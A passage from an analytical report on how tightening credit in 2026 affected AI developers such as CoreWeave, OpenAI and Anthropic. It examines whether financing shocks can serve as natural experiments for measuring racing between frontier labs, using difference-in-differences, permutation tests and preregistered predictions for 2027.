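These changes are small. An extra ten basis points on a $25 billion bond costs $25 million a year, a very small expense for Amazon. The longest bonds had already paid spreads of more than 100 basis points the year before, so a spread of 118 is weak evidence of stress.

Investors' orders fell much more sharply. The investment firm Apollo calculates that hyperscalers' bond sales attracted orders for nearly five times the bonds on offer in February, but less than twice in July. *The AI boom is increasingly built on debt* (Ma, 2026) reports that the same ratio for all investment-grade bonds fell by only about 0.5, so demand weakened mainly for hyperscalers' bonds. Accounts differ on how far orders fell for Amazon's bonds. Murugaboopathy reports a fall from 3.4 times the bonds on offer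 in March to 1.6 times in July, while Ma reports a fall from 3.2 to 2.5.

Yet the four companies in Murugaboopathy's analysis had sold about $194 billion of bonds by 7 July, 79 percent more than in all of 2025. JPMorgan's strategists attributed the wider spreads to the accelerating pace of bond sales. If they are right, credit became more expensive in July mainly because AI companies wanted to borrow so much. A researcher who treated wide spreads as a sign of scarce capital would then find that companies build faster when capital is scarce, even though the building caused the wider spreads.

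### The squeeze in the autumn

By October the problems affected the amount of lending as well as prices. *Banks are pulling back as AI's massive debt pile disconnects* (Mills, 2026) cites Financial Times figures showing that AI companies worldwide issued $113 billion of debt in June and only $23 billion in September. Jamie Dimon, JPMorgan's chief executive, confirmed that the bank was tightening credit. About $18 billion of bank loans for an Oracle data-centre campus had fallen to distressed prices.

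The fall from $113 billion to $23 billion probably exaggerates the squeeze. By October, technology companies had made nine bond sales of at least $25 billion each that year, 董 reports in *SpaceX、博通、甲骨文密集天量发债！*. Adding one more sale of that size to the September total would have more than doubled it. Goldman Sachs' running totals for AI-related debt suggest a milder slowdown, with $489 billion by late July and more than $575 billion by October. If both totals cover the same kinds of debt, borrowing averaged roughly $70 billion a month before late July and at least $30 billion a month after it. One Goldman trader blamed very large September bond sales by hyperscalers and chipmakers for pushing up long-term interest rates, which is hard to reconcile with a total of $23 billion.

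In early October, AI companies were also seeking more than $150 billion of new chip financing in about a week, by 董's count. This included $60 billion that Broadcom was arranging for Anthropic. Of that, $18 billion, or 30 percent, was junior debt, which is repaid only after senior debt. The junior share was 13 percent in the deal that Epoch AI studied. Lenders who had lost confidence in Anthropic would have been unlikely to buy so much junior debt, though the sale had only just begun. Credit in general was plentiful too. Ehsan (2026) reports in *AI Is Pushing Corporate Bond Sales to an All-Time Record* that American corporate bond sales passed their pandemic-era record that month.

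#### CoreWeave and the cost of the next loan

Investors' loss of confidence was most visible at CoreWeave. On 14 October its shares fell more than 15 percent, and the yield on the unsecured bonds it had sold in April passed 15 percent. 龙 reports in *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* that these bonds were trading for less than 80 percent of their face value. Investors would probably have demanded a yield of about 15 percent on similar new debt, though CoreWeave did not borrow at that rate.

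Investors can also buy insurance against a borrower's default, called a credit default swap. In October it cost 881 basis points a year for CoreWeave, or $881,000 to insure $10 million of debt. If s is the yearly premium and R is the share of the debt that lenders would recover, the implied chance of default within five years is about

1 − e^(−5s/(1 − R))

Under the usual assumption that lenders recover 40 percent, CoreWeave's premium implies a 52 percent chance of default. Oracle's, which reached a record 261 basis points that month, implies about 20 percent. Sellers of this insurance also charge for taking the risk, so they probably think default is less likely than these estimates.

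CoreWeave's existing business had barely become more expensive to finance. *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 96 percent of its debt costs about 7 percent, because most of its customers have top credit ratings and their contracts reassure lenders. Even if CoreWeave had to replace the other 4 percent at 15.5 percent, its average rate would be only about 7.3 percent. The higher rate would instead affect any expansion that CoreWeave could not finance by borrowing against a strong customer's contract. For that expansion, the simple contest model implies that a rise from 7 to 15 percent would cut desired compute by about a fifth.

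CoreWeave also shows that credit can tighten while demand for computing stays strong. Its chief executive told staff that the company had $104.2 billion of unfilled orders and had received more than $25 billion of new commitments in the third quarter. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, similarly described demand from neoclouds as "off the charts" but capital as scarce. Both executives have an interest in talking up demand, and some customers may be unable to pay for their orders. Still, if customers were signing contracts that CoreWeave could not afford to fulfil, the shortage of money was slowing construction even without a fall in demand.

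### Some companies could still sell shares

A company that cannot borrow can try to sell shares, but in the autumn of 2026 investors were selective about which shares they bought. Firmus, a neocloud backed by Nvidia, shelved a stock market listing that it had hoped would value it at more than $30 billion. OpenAI cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion after securing about $11 billion, according to *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch* (Ma, 2026).

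Meta announced plans to raise $95 billion by selling shares. It said it had enough money for its current needs, but that a committee of its board thought it prudent to raise more "before even more companies have absorbed available capital in the market". Fear of a shortage can increase fundraising just before capital becomes scarce, so an event study that began in October might count Meta's plan as a sign of easy money.

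Anthropic had no trouble raising money. The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026) reports that the company sold its shares for $83 each in November, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed. IANS's *Anthropic IPO* (2026) reports that the IPO and a private sale at the same time raised $107.3 billion, more than twice the total debt in Epoch AI's case study. Trading opened at $111.50, so investors would probably have paid more.

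OpenAI's prospects had meanwhile worsened. Its annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier, and its quarterly results were running nearly 20 percent below its own projections, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). News of the missed targets triggered a sell-off of technology shares in early December, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Fears Over OpenAI Missing Revenue Targets Prompt Tech Sell-Off* (2026). Euronews' *What happened to OpenAI’s $20bn?* (2026) had covered a similar scare on 9 October, days before CoreWeave's bonds collapsed.

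The credit tightening of 2026 varied by company and did not reach every developer. Neoclouds and Oracle faced much worse terms, OpenAI got less than it wanted, and Anthropic had more money than ever. Bank of America's analysts thought capital was still ample for companies with good credit ratings and for projects that suppliers guaranteed.

### Is it a natural experiment?

Several things made credit dearer in 2026, and most of them could also have changed developers' behaviour directly:

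| Why credit became dearer | How it could also affect developers | Likely error in the estimated effect of money |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Reserve rate rises and heavy government borrowing | Customers cut their spending on AI | Too large |
| AI companies' own record borrowing | The borrowing is a result of racing | Too small |
| Cheap Chinese models | Developers hurry to stay ahead | Too small |
| Disappointing AI revenue | The prize looks smaller | Too large |
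| Local opposition to data centres | Builders lose permits or power connections | Too large |

These errors point in different directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out.

General interest rates come closest to what a researcher needs, because AI did not cause them to rise, except perhaps a little through its effect on the economy. In October the yield on ten-year American government bonds passed 5.3 percent, and the federal deficit for the year that had just ended was almost $2 trillion. Japanese government bonds were paying more than 3 percent, which gave Japanese investors less reason to lend abroad.

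But AI had grown large enough to affect interest rates. Between 22 September and 7 October, one measure of expected interest rates in the distant future rose by 47 basis points, while two-year rates, which follow expectations about the Federal Reserve, did not move. Goldman trader Ilir Xholi blamed AI companies' bond sales, which he argued were competing with the government for the same long-term lenders. If he is right, AI borrowing affects the ten-year yield, and only the short-term rate is still a plausible instrument. Yet that rate did not move in those two weeks, just before the worst of the squeeze. Even short-term rates may depend partly on AI, since AI investment made up more than half of American economic growth in recent quarters, and the Federal Reserve responds to growth.

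General interest rates also explain too little of what happened to the weakest borrowers. If those rates had been two percentage points lower, CoreWeave's bonds would still have yielded about 13 percent. The part of the yield that general rates don't explain reflects investors' doubts about CoreWeave and AI, which are the capability expectations a study needs to hold fixed.

These expectations affected Oracle's debt. Axios' *The growing jitters over hyperscaler debt* reports that the cost of insuring it reached 212 basis points in late July, then a record, as traders considered how cheap, open Chinese models would affect the profits from renting out computing power. Kimi K3 had come out on 16 July. News about what AI could do had made credit more expensive for a company that builds data centres, and the same news could make an American developer hurry. The weak demand for hyperscalers' bonds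 had a different cause, because Apollo reported the fall in orders on 15 July, the day before K3's release.

Opposition to data centres causes a similar problem. A county that refuses a permit both delays construction and makes lenders warier. If researchers found that projects with expensive loans finished late, they would have to check whether the loans caused the delays or the permit refusals caused both.

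Differences between borrowers are more useful for measuring the effect of credit than the overall tightening. Two data-centre projects might have similar sites, permits and customers, but one may have agreed its loan in May while the other was still negotiating in October. If the timing depended on when the companies could get land and power, and not on when credit looked cheap, the second project's delay would be decent evidence of how financing affects construction, but showing an effect on racing would take further evidence.

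### What has happened so far

Some data-centre construction has slowed. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report on project delays, public backlash and nervous investors. A data-centre executive told the newspaper that financing a data centre was "much harder today". These accounts do not separate delays caused by lenders from those caused by protests or missing equipment.

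The largest companies have not cut their investment plans. In July, Goldman Sachs expected hyperscalers to invest about $750 billion in 2026. By November, the companies themselves planned to invest about $800 billion that year and more than $1 trillion in 2027. Some were spending more cash than their businesses generated. In the third quarter, Amazon's business generated $42.4 billion in cash, while the company spent $77.3 billion on property and equipment, according to *The $50 Billion Week and the Buildout's Debt Challenge* (Moltzen, 2026). Alphabet's free cash flow for the quarter was minus $9.1 billion.

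Plans like these will expose the hyperscalers to changes in credit conditions for the first time. Goldman expected their operating cash flow in 2026 to be about $778 billion, slightly more than their investment. For 2027 it forecasts $1.2 trillion of investment and only $1.1 trillion of cash flow, with debt funding at least 35 percent of the investment. Goldman also warns that expensive credit could delay construction and leave chipmakers short of orders in 2027 and 2028.

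Anthropic kept expanding. Its revenue grew by nearly 50 percent between the second and third quarters, and its free cash flow turned positive. *Anthropic IPO Raises $107B at $1.5T Valuation* (Blake, 2026) reports that the company's listing documents show more than $900 billion of commitments to buy computing power, including about $450 billion of data-centre contracts through 2030. The data-centre contracts would cost more than $110 billion a year if spread evenly over four years.

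Frontier developers also kept releasing models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and it set a record on Epoch AI's capability index. Although OpenAI was short of its fundraising target, it released a flagship model, GPT-6.2 Astra, within about a week of Anthropic's release, and the model roughly matched Fable 5.2 on the index.

#### Why the November releases do not refute the hypothesis

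The companies that supplied the computing for these models had paid or signed contracts for it well before October. Since a large data centre takes about two years to build, much of the computing that OpenAI and Anthropic used in 2026 was financed in 2024 and 2025. A tightening of credit that began in the autumn could have affected at most the last few weeks of work on either model.

The protection will last for some time. Anthropic's chip lenders agreed their terms before the market turned, and they expect to have paid out around $24 billion by the summer of 2027. Unless they get out of the agreement, the chips will arrive however expensive new loans become. Many of the data centres are also already funded, because lenders supplied the money before construction began.

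Tighter credit could even speed up releases at first if developers have large commitments. A developer that owes fixed payments for computing and cannot borrow more has good reason to release a new model early, like the cash-short company at the start of this report. Such early releases would count against the hypothesis.

### Predictions for 2027

The hypothesis is easier to test fairly if the tests are fixed before the results come in. The following dates allow for the delays between money and behaviour, and the tests compare companies with scarce money to companies with plenty:

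| By | Would support the hypothesis | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 May 2027 | Oracle and the neoclouds cut their building plans for 2027, while Microsoft and Alphabet keep theirs | All of them keep their plans, or all cut by similar proportions |
| 30 September 2027 | Outside evaluators get at least a week longer with OpenAI's flagship models than in 2026, with no such change at Anthropic | Evaluators get less time at OpenAI, with no such change at Anthropic |
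| 31 December 2027 | OpenAI's average gap between flagship models in 2027 is at least 60 days, while Anthropic's stays close to its 2026 level | OpenAI's average gap stays near 35 days or shrinks |

The first test is the most likely to support the hypothesis, but it is also the weakest, because it would show only that scarce money reduces building, which few people doubt.

A change in testing windows would be better evidence about haste. It would also distinguish the hypothesis from theoretical models in which expensive money makes developers impatient, because those predict shorter windows. The comparison should use the same evaluators and similar AI systems in both years, and exclude any extra time that comes from the government's early-access programme.

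The 60-day threshold allows for chance. Segreto's count puts OpenAI's average gap at 35 days in the first half of 2026, or about ten gaps a year. A 60-day average would leave only about six in 2027. If OpenAI's gaps vary as much as Anthropic's have, with a standard deviation of 25 days, the standard error of the difference is

25 × √(1/10 + 1/6) ≈ 13 days

An increase from 35 to 60 days would be almost twice that. A rise to 45 days could easily be luck.

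The second and third tests only work while OpenAI is short of money. It may sell shares to the public in 2027, and if it raised as much as Anthropic did, the contrast between them would disappear. OpenAI's weak sales are a more serious problem, because a developer that expects a smaller prize might also slow down. The tests would be more convincing if OpenAI's revenue recovered while its funding remained tight. The evidence would be stronger still if credit eased later in the year and OpenAI sped up before its revenue or models had improved, because money would then be the most natural explanation.

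The list leaves out training compute because tighter credit may not affect it much until 2028 or later. A fall in chip orders during 2027 would be an early sign of smaller training runs.

#### If developers slow down on purpose

Developers may also delay models in 2027 for safety reasons. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown in September 2026, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei proposed a law that might make a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Later that month, Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases.

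A law like Amodei's would lengthen the time between model releases at rich and poor developers alike, so comparing them would remove much of its effect. A voluntary slowdown is harder to account for, because one company might choose it and the other might not. A developer short of money would also have good reason to describe a delay as caution, and investors might withhold money from one that had promised to go slowly.

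The developer's use of computing would help to tell the two apart. A company that is short of money should rent fewer chips, hire fewer people and look for cheaper ways to train. If OpenAI held back a finished model for months of extra testing while renting every chip it could get, a lack of money would probably not be the reason for the delay.

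## Comparing developers and reading their records

The shocks to AI financing did not affect every developer equally. OpenAI and Anthropic have depended on outside investors. If they slow down when credit tightens and Google and Meta do not, the tighter credit is a likely reason, because all four companies see the same news about AI.

The equation for this difference-in-differences comparison is

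Yᵢₜ = aᵢ + mₜ + βDᵢPₜ + eᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the outcome for developer i in period t, such as the average number of days between its releases.
- aᵢ is that developer's usual level, which allows for some developers always being slower than others.
- mₜ is anything that affects all developers equally in that period.
- Dᵢ is 1 for developers that need outside money and 0 for the rest.
- Pₜ is 0 before the shock and 1 after it, so DᵢPₜ is 1 only for exposed developers after the shock.
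- β is the effect of the shock on exposed developers.
- eᵢₜ is everything else, including luck.

The estimate of β is misleading if something in e, such as demand for the coding tools that OpenAI and Anthropic both sell, changes for the exposed developers at the same time as their financing.

A useful check is to repeat the analysis on dates when nothing happened. Zhang and colleagues did this in a study of how a model's price affects its use. They built an instrument from the eight weeks after DeepSeek released R1, then rebuilt it for other eight-week windows. It looked strong in all 26 windows, and the estimate from the DeepSeek window was in the middle of the range. The instrument reflected a lasting difference between cheap and expensive models, so they did not treat it as evidence about DeepSeek. A study of financing would have the same problem if OpenAI and Anthropic also seemed to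 slow down after dates when their financing had not changed.

### Which developers need outside money?

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) supports the basic division between OpenAI and Anthropic, which mostly rent their computing power, and Google and Meta, which mostly own theirs. But the companies also do business with each other. Google rents chips to Anthropic, and Anthropic has agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for one data centre and part of another. Meta has signed large contracts to rent from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. If Anthropic's funding tightened, Google and xAI could therefore lose some income.

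Anthropic may no longer belong in the exposed group. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a commentary on the company's stock market prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) calculates that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. Its cash flow in the first half of 2026 was $3.9 billion. Alphabet, supposedly in the unexposed group, had negative free cash flow in the third quarter. A researcher who used the 2024 groups to study the autumn 2026 credit squeeze would treat a company with plenty of cash as short of money.

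That cash is still small next to the roughly $800 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spend on computing. Anthropic could easily get through a few months of tight funding, but several years of it might force the company to cut back.

Researchers should therefore reassign the groups before each shock, using the latest accounts. They could also replace the yes-or-no D with the share of next year's planned spending that a developer must raise from outside. Google might then score 0.1 and a start-up 0.9.

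### Too few developers

The usual formulas for statistical uncertainty are unreliable with only a handful of companies, but a permutation test avoids them. Suppose a study covers seven developers, two of them exposed. The researcher calculates β for the real pair, then recalculates it as if each of the other possible pairs had been exposed instead. This gives 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 values of β, one for each possible pair.

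The p-value is the share of pairs whose slowdown is at least as large as the real pair's. The real pair is one of the 21 pairs, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1/21, or about 0.048. Researchers usually require a p-value below 0.05, so the result meets that threshold only if OpenAI and Anthropic slow down more than every other pair. If one other pair slows down more, the p-value is 2/21, or about 0.095. More precise data on the same seven developers would not lower the minimum.

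| Developers exposed | Developers not exposed | Possible assignments | Smallest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 7 | 0.143 |
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 5 | 21 | 0.048 |
| 3 | 4 | 35 | 0.029 |

The second row compares OpenAI and Anthropic with Google and Meta alone. This comparison cannot meet the usual standard even if the results fit the hypothesis perfectly. Adding comparison developers is difficult because several other leading developers are start-ups that also need investors.

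Measuring exposure as a share makes smaller p-values possible. If all seven developers have different shares, there are 5,040 ways to assign them, so the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0002. A p-value that low would require developers' slowdowns to follow their need for money closely, so errors in measuring that need would matter a great deal.

Studying two shocks also helps. If the real pair slowed most both times, the p-value could be as low as 1/441, or about 0.002, assuming the two results are independent. But if OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing down for some lasting reason of their own, they could slow most both times even if money had no effect. A squeeze followed by a period of easy credit would be a better test, because a steady trend could not make the same pair slow most in the squeeze and then speed up most afterwards.

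### When rivals respond

The comparison can also miss part of the effect because rivals react to one another, as in the earlier example of release gaps. Suppose exposed developers take 10 days longer between releases after a squeeze, and the others take 6 days longer because they face less competitive pressure. The comparison gives an effect of 4 days, but if two of the seven developers are exposed, the average slowdown is about 7 days.

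A small model shows where the missing days go. Let s be the number of days by which the squeeze would slow exposed developers if their rivals did not react. Let r be the number of days by which each group slows for every day that the other group slows. If x is the total slowdown of the exposed group and y that of the others, then

x = s + ry

y = rx

x − y = s/(1 + r)

In the example, r is 0.6 and s is 6.4. The squeeze itself slows the exposed developers by 6.4 days, and they slow by another 3.6 days because their rivals also slow down.

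The others might instead speed up to win customers from a weakened rival, as the contest model predicts when there are three or more evenly matched developers. They might also get more chips. According to Epoch AI, about half of Google's computing power for machine learning goes to its cloud business. If Anthropic rented less of that computing power, Google could use more for its own models.

Suppose r is −0.3 and the squeeze is as strong as before:

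| How rivals respond | Exposed developers | Other developers | Effect the comparison reports | Average change across all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They slow down too (r = 0.6) | 10 days slower | 6 days slower | 4 days | 7.1 days slower |
| They speed up (r = −0.3) | 7 days slower | 2.1 days faster | 9.1 days | 0.5 days slower |

The comparison gives an estimate more than twice as large in the second case, although the industry as a whole has hardly slowed. A government that wanted to slow the race by tightening credit could wrongly conclude from this estimate that the policy would work well. To correct the estimate, researchers need to know r, so they have to measure how developers respond to each other.

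#### One week after a rival

Zhang and colleagues found that Anthropic had the largest revenue of any developer on OpenRouter in 106 of the 116 weeks they examined. Anthropic released eight of the 30 frontier models that entered the market in that time, and its median release came a week after a rival's.

A week is shorter than would be expected by chance. Rivals released the other 22 models, or one every 5.3 weeks on average. If Anthropic and its rivals had all released models at random times, the median time between an Anthropic release and the last rival release before it would have been 5.3 × ln 2, or about 3.7 weeks.

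But there are only eight releases, and because the data are weekly, "one week" could mean anything from a day to almost two weeks. For the median to be one week, at least four of the eight must have come that soon after a rival's release. The probability of this happening by chance is about 3 percent if the cutoff is 7 days and 22 percent if it is 14. The result also depends on which rival models count. Under a broader definition that includes any model of comparable ability, Zhang and colleagues find that leading models face a new rival more than once every two weeks, so a gap of one week would be ordinary.

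Even if the bunching is real, developers may not be reacting to each other's launches. When Claude Opus 5 followed Kimi K3, for example, Anthropic could at most have changed the launch date of a model that was nearly ready. Developers may also favour the same times of year. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a wave of launches around the Lunar New Year in February 2026 by Alibaba, ByteDance, Zhipu, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The paper argues that companies choose this period because they expect their competitors to do the same. That is a form of rivalry, but a developer can plan for it months ahead without hurrying. Two of these models, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, came out on the same day, so each company had little time to react to the other's launch.

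The order of releases could help separate these explanations. If Anthropic reacts to rivals that ignore it, its launches should often come just after theirs and seldom just before. If Anthropic and its rivals all follow the same calendar, both orders should be common. The median wait after a rival's release cannot show which pattern holds.

Zhang and colleagues describe Anthropic's releases as partly a response to rivals. In their model of a release race, two developers take turns, each launching one to two months after the other when releases are cheap and five to six months after when they are expensive. The real gap is much shorter, but this is weak evidence against the model because the model uses monthly time steps and has only two developers.

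None of this shows how financing affects the race, since a rival's launch gives both rich and poor developers a reason to hurry. It also isn't enough to estimate r, because researchers would need to know how many days a developer moved its launch, and the gap between two launches doesn't show the date the developer originally planned.

### The collapse of FTX

A shock to a single investor may be easier to separate from news about AI. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022 because it could not repay its customers, a problem unrelated to AI. In April 2022, Anthropic had announced a $580 million funding round led by FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, with about $500 million coming from FTX.

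Anthropic already had FTX's money when FTX went bankrupt. FTX had bought shares, so Anthropic did not have to repay it, and the bankruptcy estate later sold the shares to other investors for more than $1.3 billion. But Anthropic lost a wealthy backer that might have invested again.

Anthropic soon found other investors. Google invested about $300 million around the start of 2023, and Anthropic raised $450 million that May in a round led by Spark Capital. In September, Amazon agreed to invest up to $4 billion, eight times as much as FTX had. If FTX's collapse left Anthropic short of money, the shortage probably lasted a few months.

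An effect that brief would be very hard to detect. Anthropic did not release its first Claude model to the public until March 2023, so there is no earlier release record for comparison. ChatGPT is a much more likely reason for that launch than the loss of a major investor, since OpenAI released ChatGPT 19 days after FTX filed for bankruptcy and Anthropic's launch came about four months after the filing. Because the shock hit only one developer, a permutation test with seven developers could not give a p-value below 0.14.

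The exclusion restriction is also doubtful. FTX's charitable fund had paid for AI safety research, so FTX's collapse also took money from outside researchers who might have tested models or pressed developers to be careful.

Anthropic's internal plans from 11 to 30 November 2022 could still be informative. If the company postponed a training run or stopped hiring before ChatGPT's release on 30 November, ChatGPT could not have been the cause.

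### Documents that could tell the explanations apart

Unlike release dates, a company's records can show why it changed its plans. The best evidence would be a dated launch plan, a later change to it, and a reason written down at the time. For example, board minutes might show that a developer moved a launch from June to April because it planned to raise money in May.

Such a document would show that financing affected the launch, but it would support the capital-accelerant hypothesis only if it showed that plentiful money caused the haste. Evidence that a developer rushed out a model because it was short of cash would not do that. Supporting evidence could show that a developer approved an earlier launch after raising more than it had asked for, or that investors paid a very high price on condition that the developer met a demanding growth target.

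Investment contracts are a good place to look for conditions like these. For example, OpenAI's March 2025 funding round allowed SoftBank to cut the total from $40 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI did not change its corporate structure by the end of the year. That condition concerned who controls the company, but a similar one about a model's release date would be direct evidence of pressure from investors.

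General talk of competition is much less useful, because executives would talk about it whether or not money mattered. Some invented probabilities show the difference:

| Document | Chance of finding it if cheap money speeds up launches | Chance if it does not | Belief in the hypothesis after finding it, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| An executive says competition is intense | 95% | 90% | 51% |
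| Minutes show a launch moved up because money was plentiful | 20% | 2% | 91% |

Not finding the minutes would lower the estimate from 50 percent to only about 45 percent, because companies rarely publish such documents and may never write the reason down.

### What the public record contains

Anthropic's prospectus is the fullest account a frontier developer has given of its finances. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the prospectus devotes about 94 pages to risks. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that Anthropic links its success to having the best frontier models. The company also warns that the models' abilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures.

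This is an admission that development could outpace safety, but it is weak evidence that it has, and it does not identify money as the cause. Companies list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. Mills suggests that shareholder pressure could increasingly bring Anthropic's commercial aims into conflict with its safety commitments. The journalist's prediction is reasonable, but neither Mills nor Nolan reports that Anthropic changed a launch date because of a funding round.

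The contracts in the prospectus are more informative than the warnings. Some of Anthropic's computing agreements require minimum payments even if its customers cut their spending, which they can do fairly quickly. If Anthropic failed to meet certain obligations, it could trigger defaults on other agreements, have to repay debts early and lose access to computing power. These terms give the company a strong reason to keep revenue growing, which it does mainly through new models. Easy financing in one year may therefore add to the pressure to release models in later years, even if capital is expensive by then.

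Other facts suggest that a lack of money was not holding Anthropic back. The company acknowledges that it underestimated how much computing it would need, so at least part of its past shortage came from its own forecasts. With $131 billion in hand, it is also unlikely to have cancelled a training run for lack of money. Cheap capital may still have encouraged Anthropic to plan on a larger scale.

Mowshowitz also finds that Anthropic does not intend to slow down on its own, and that it expects to lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve AI. This is clear evidence that the company feels competitive pressure, but it doesn't show that cheap capital adds to that pressure, because a developer funded entirely by its profits could have written the same thing.

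#### Launches near funding events

One could speculate from the dates that Anthropic's fundraising affected its model releases. In late May 2026 it raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). On 1 June it announced that it had filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, and that the share sale would depend on "market conditions and other factors" (Anthropic, 2026). It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June and Fable 5.2 on 9 November, two weeks after the prospectus became public.

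A company about to sell shares has a reason to show off a strong new model. But Anthropic was releasing a model every 39 days, so there was almost a one in five chance of a launch within eight days of the filing even if the two were unrelated. Fable 5 also came out too late to help close the May round, unless investors had seen it privately.

#### Testimony and public statements

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026, three times as much as in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Testimony is better evidence of the amount than a press leak, but the amount does not show why OpenAI planned to spend so much. The reason might be that investors were generous, that OpenAI expected enormous demand, or that Anthropic was catching up.

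The figure is more useful as a record of what OpenAI planned before credit tightened. If its accounts eventually show that it spent much less than planned while customers were waiting for capacity, a lack of money would be the natural explanation. If customers were not waiting, weak sales could explain the shortfall just as well.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more specific after DeepSeek released R1. In January 2025 he wrote on X that it was "invigorating to have a new competitor" and that "we will pull up some releases". This is good evidence that OpenAI reacts to rivals, because Altman gave both a cause and a change of plan. He did not mention investors, or say which releases OpenAI would move or how far.

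Employees' statements have mostly been less specific. Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's work on controlling very capable AI, wrote when he resigned in May 2024 that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". The people who told the Financial Times about shorter testing in 2025 blamed competition from other developers. They may not have known about talks with investors, so their silence on money is weak evidence that it played no part. Finance staff and board members would be more likely to know, but they seldom speak publicly.

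### The data that researchers need

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) list the data that would help economists judge whether AI progress will become self-reinforcing. In one of the feedback loops they study, better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for more computing power, which produces better models. They note that developers' budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current revenue, and they call for credible estimates of how developers' financing costs, for both shares and debt, respond to changes in AI capabilities.

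Besides the shortage of training-compute estimates, several other gaps listed by Cunningham and colleagues would hamper a study of racing. They found no data on the computing power that developers use to run AI systems that help with research, and developers have not published consistent figures for research spending over time.

They also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the computing or twice the staff, which would be an inexpensive way to learn how much each matters. A study of financing could ask the same managers how much earlier they would release their next model with twice the budget, and how much of the time saved would come from shorter testing. Their answers would be guesses, but managers who plan launches should guess better than outsiders. Anthropic has agreed to let independent evaluators work inside the company, according to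 Mowshowitz. These evaluators could record the planned testing time for each model before anyone knows whether the schedule will slip.

Financing costs are hard to measure even when the deals are public. At a valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic had to sell 6.7 percent of itself to raise $65 billion. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of its November listing, it would have had to sell 4.3 percent to raise the same amount. The drop could be because investors expected higher profits or because they were willing to accept a lower return on the same profits. Only the second is cheaper capital in the sense the hypothesis requires. Now that Anthropic's shares trade every day, researchers can at least observe how the price moves when a model's test results are unexpectedly good or bad.

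An estimate of how financing responds to capabilities would not show how financing affects racing, because it measures an effect in the other direction. But it could help to remove the confounder. In the worked example at the start of this report, each unit of expectations raised financing by d = 1 unit, and the true effect of financing on racing was 0.2. Adjusting for a measure of expectations that was half noise gave an estimate of 0.87. A researcher who knew d could do much better with the same noisy measure, M:

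w = F − dM

Subtracting dM removes the part of financing that comes from expectations. What remains is the outside change in financing, z, plus noise that has no connection with racing. The researcher can therefore use w as an instrument, and the estimate is

Cov(R, w) / Cov(F, w) = 0.2

This works only if the researcher has an accurate value for d. If the true value is 1 but the researcher uses 0.9, the estimate rises to 0.49. If the researcher uses 1.1, it falls to −0.47, which would suggest that easier financing makes developers race less. Even a 3 percent error could raise the estimate by half. Cunningham and colleagues list no existing estimate of how financing costs respond to capabilities.
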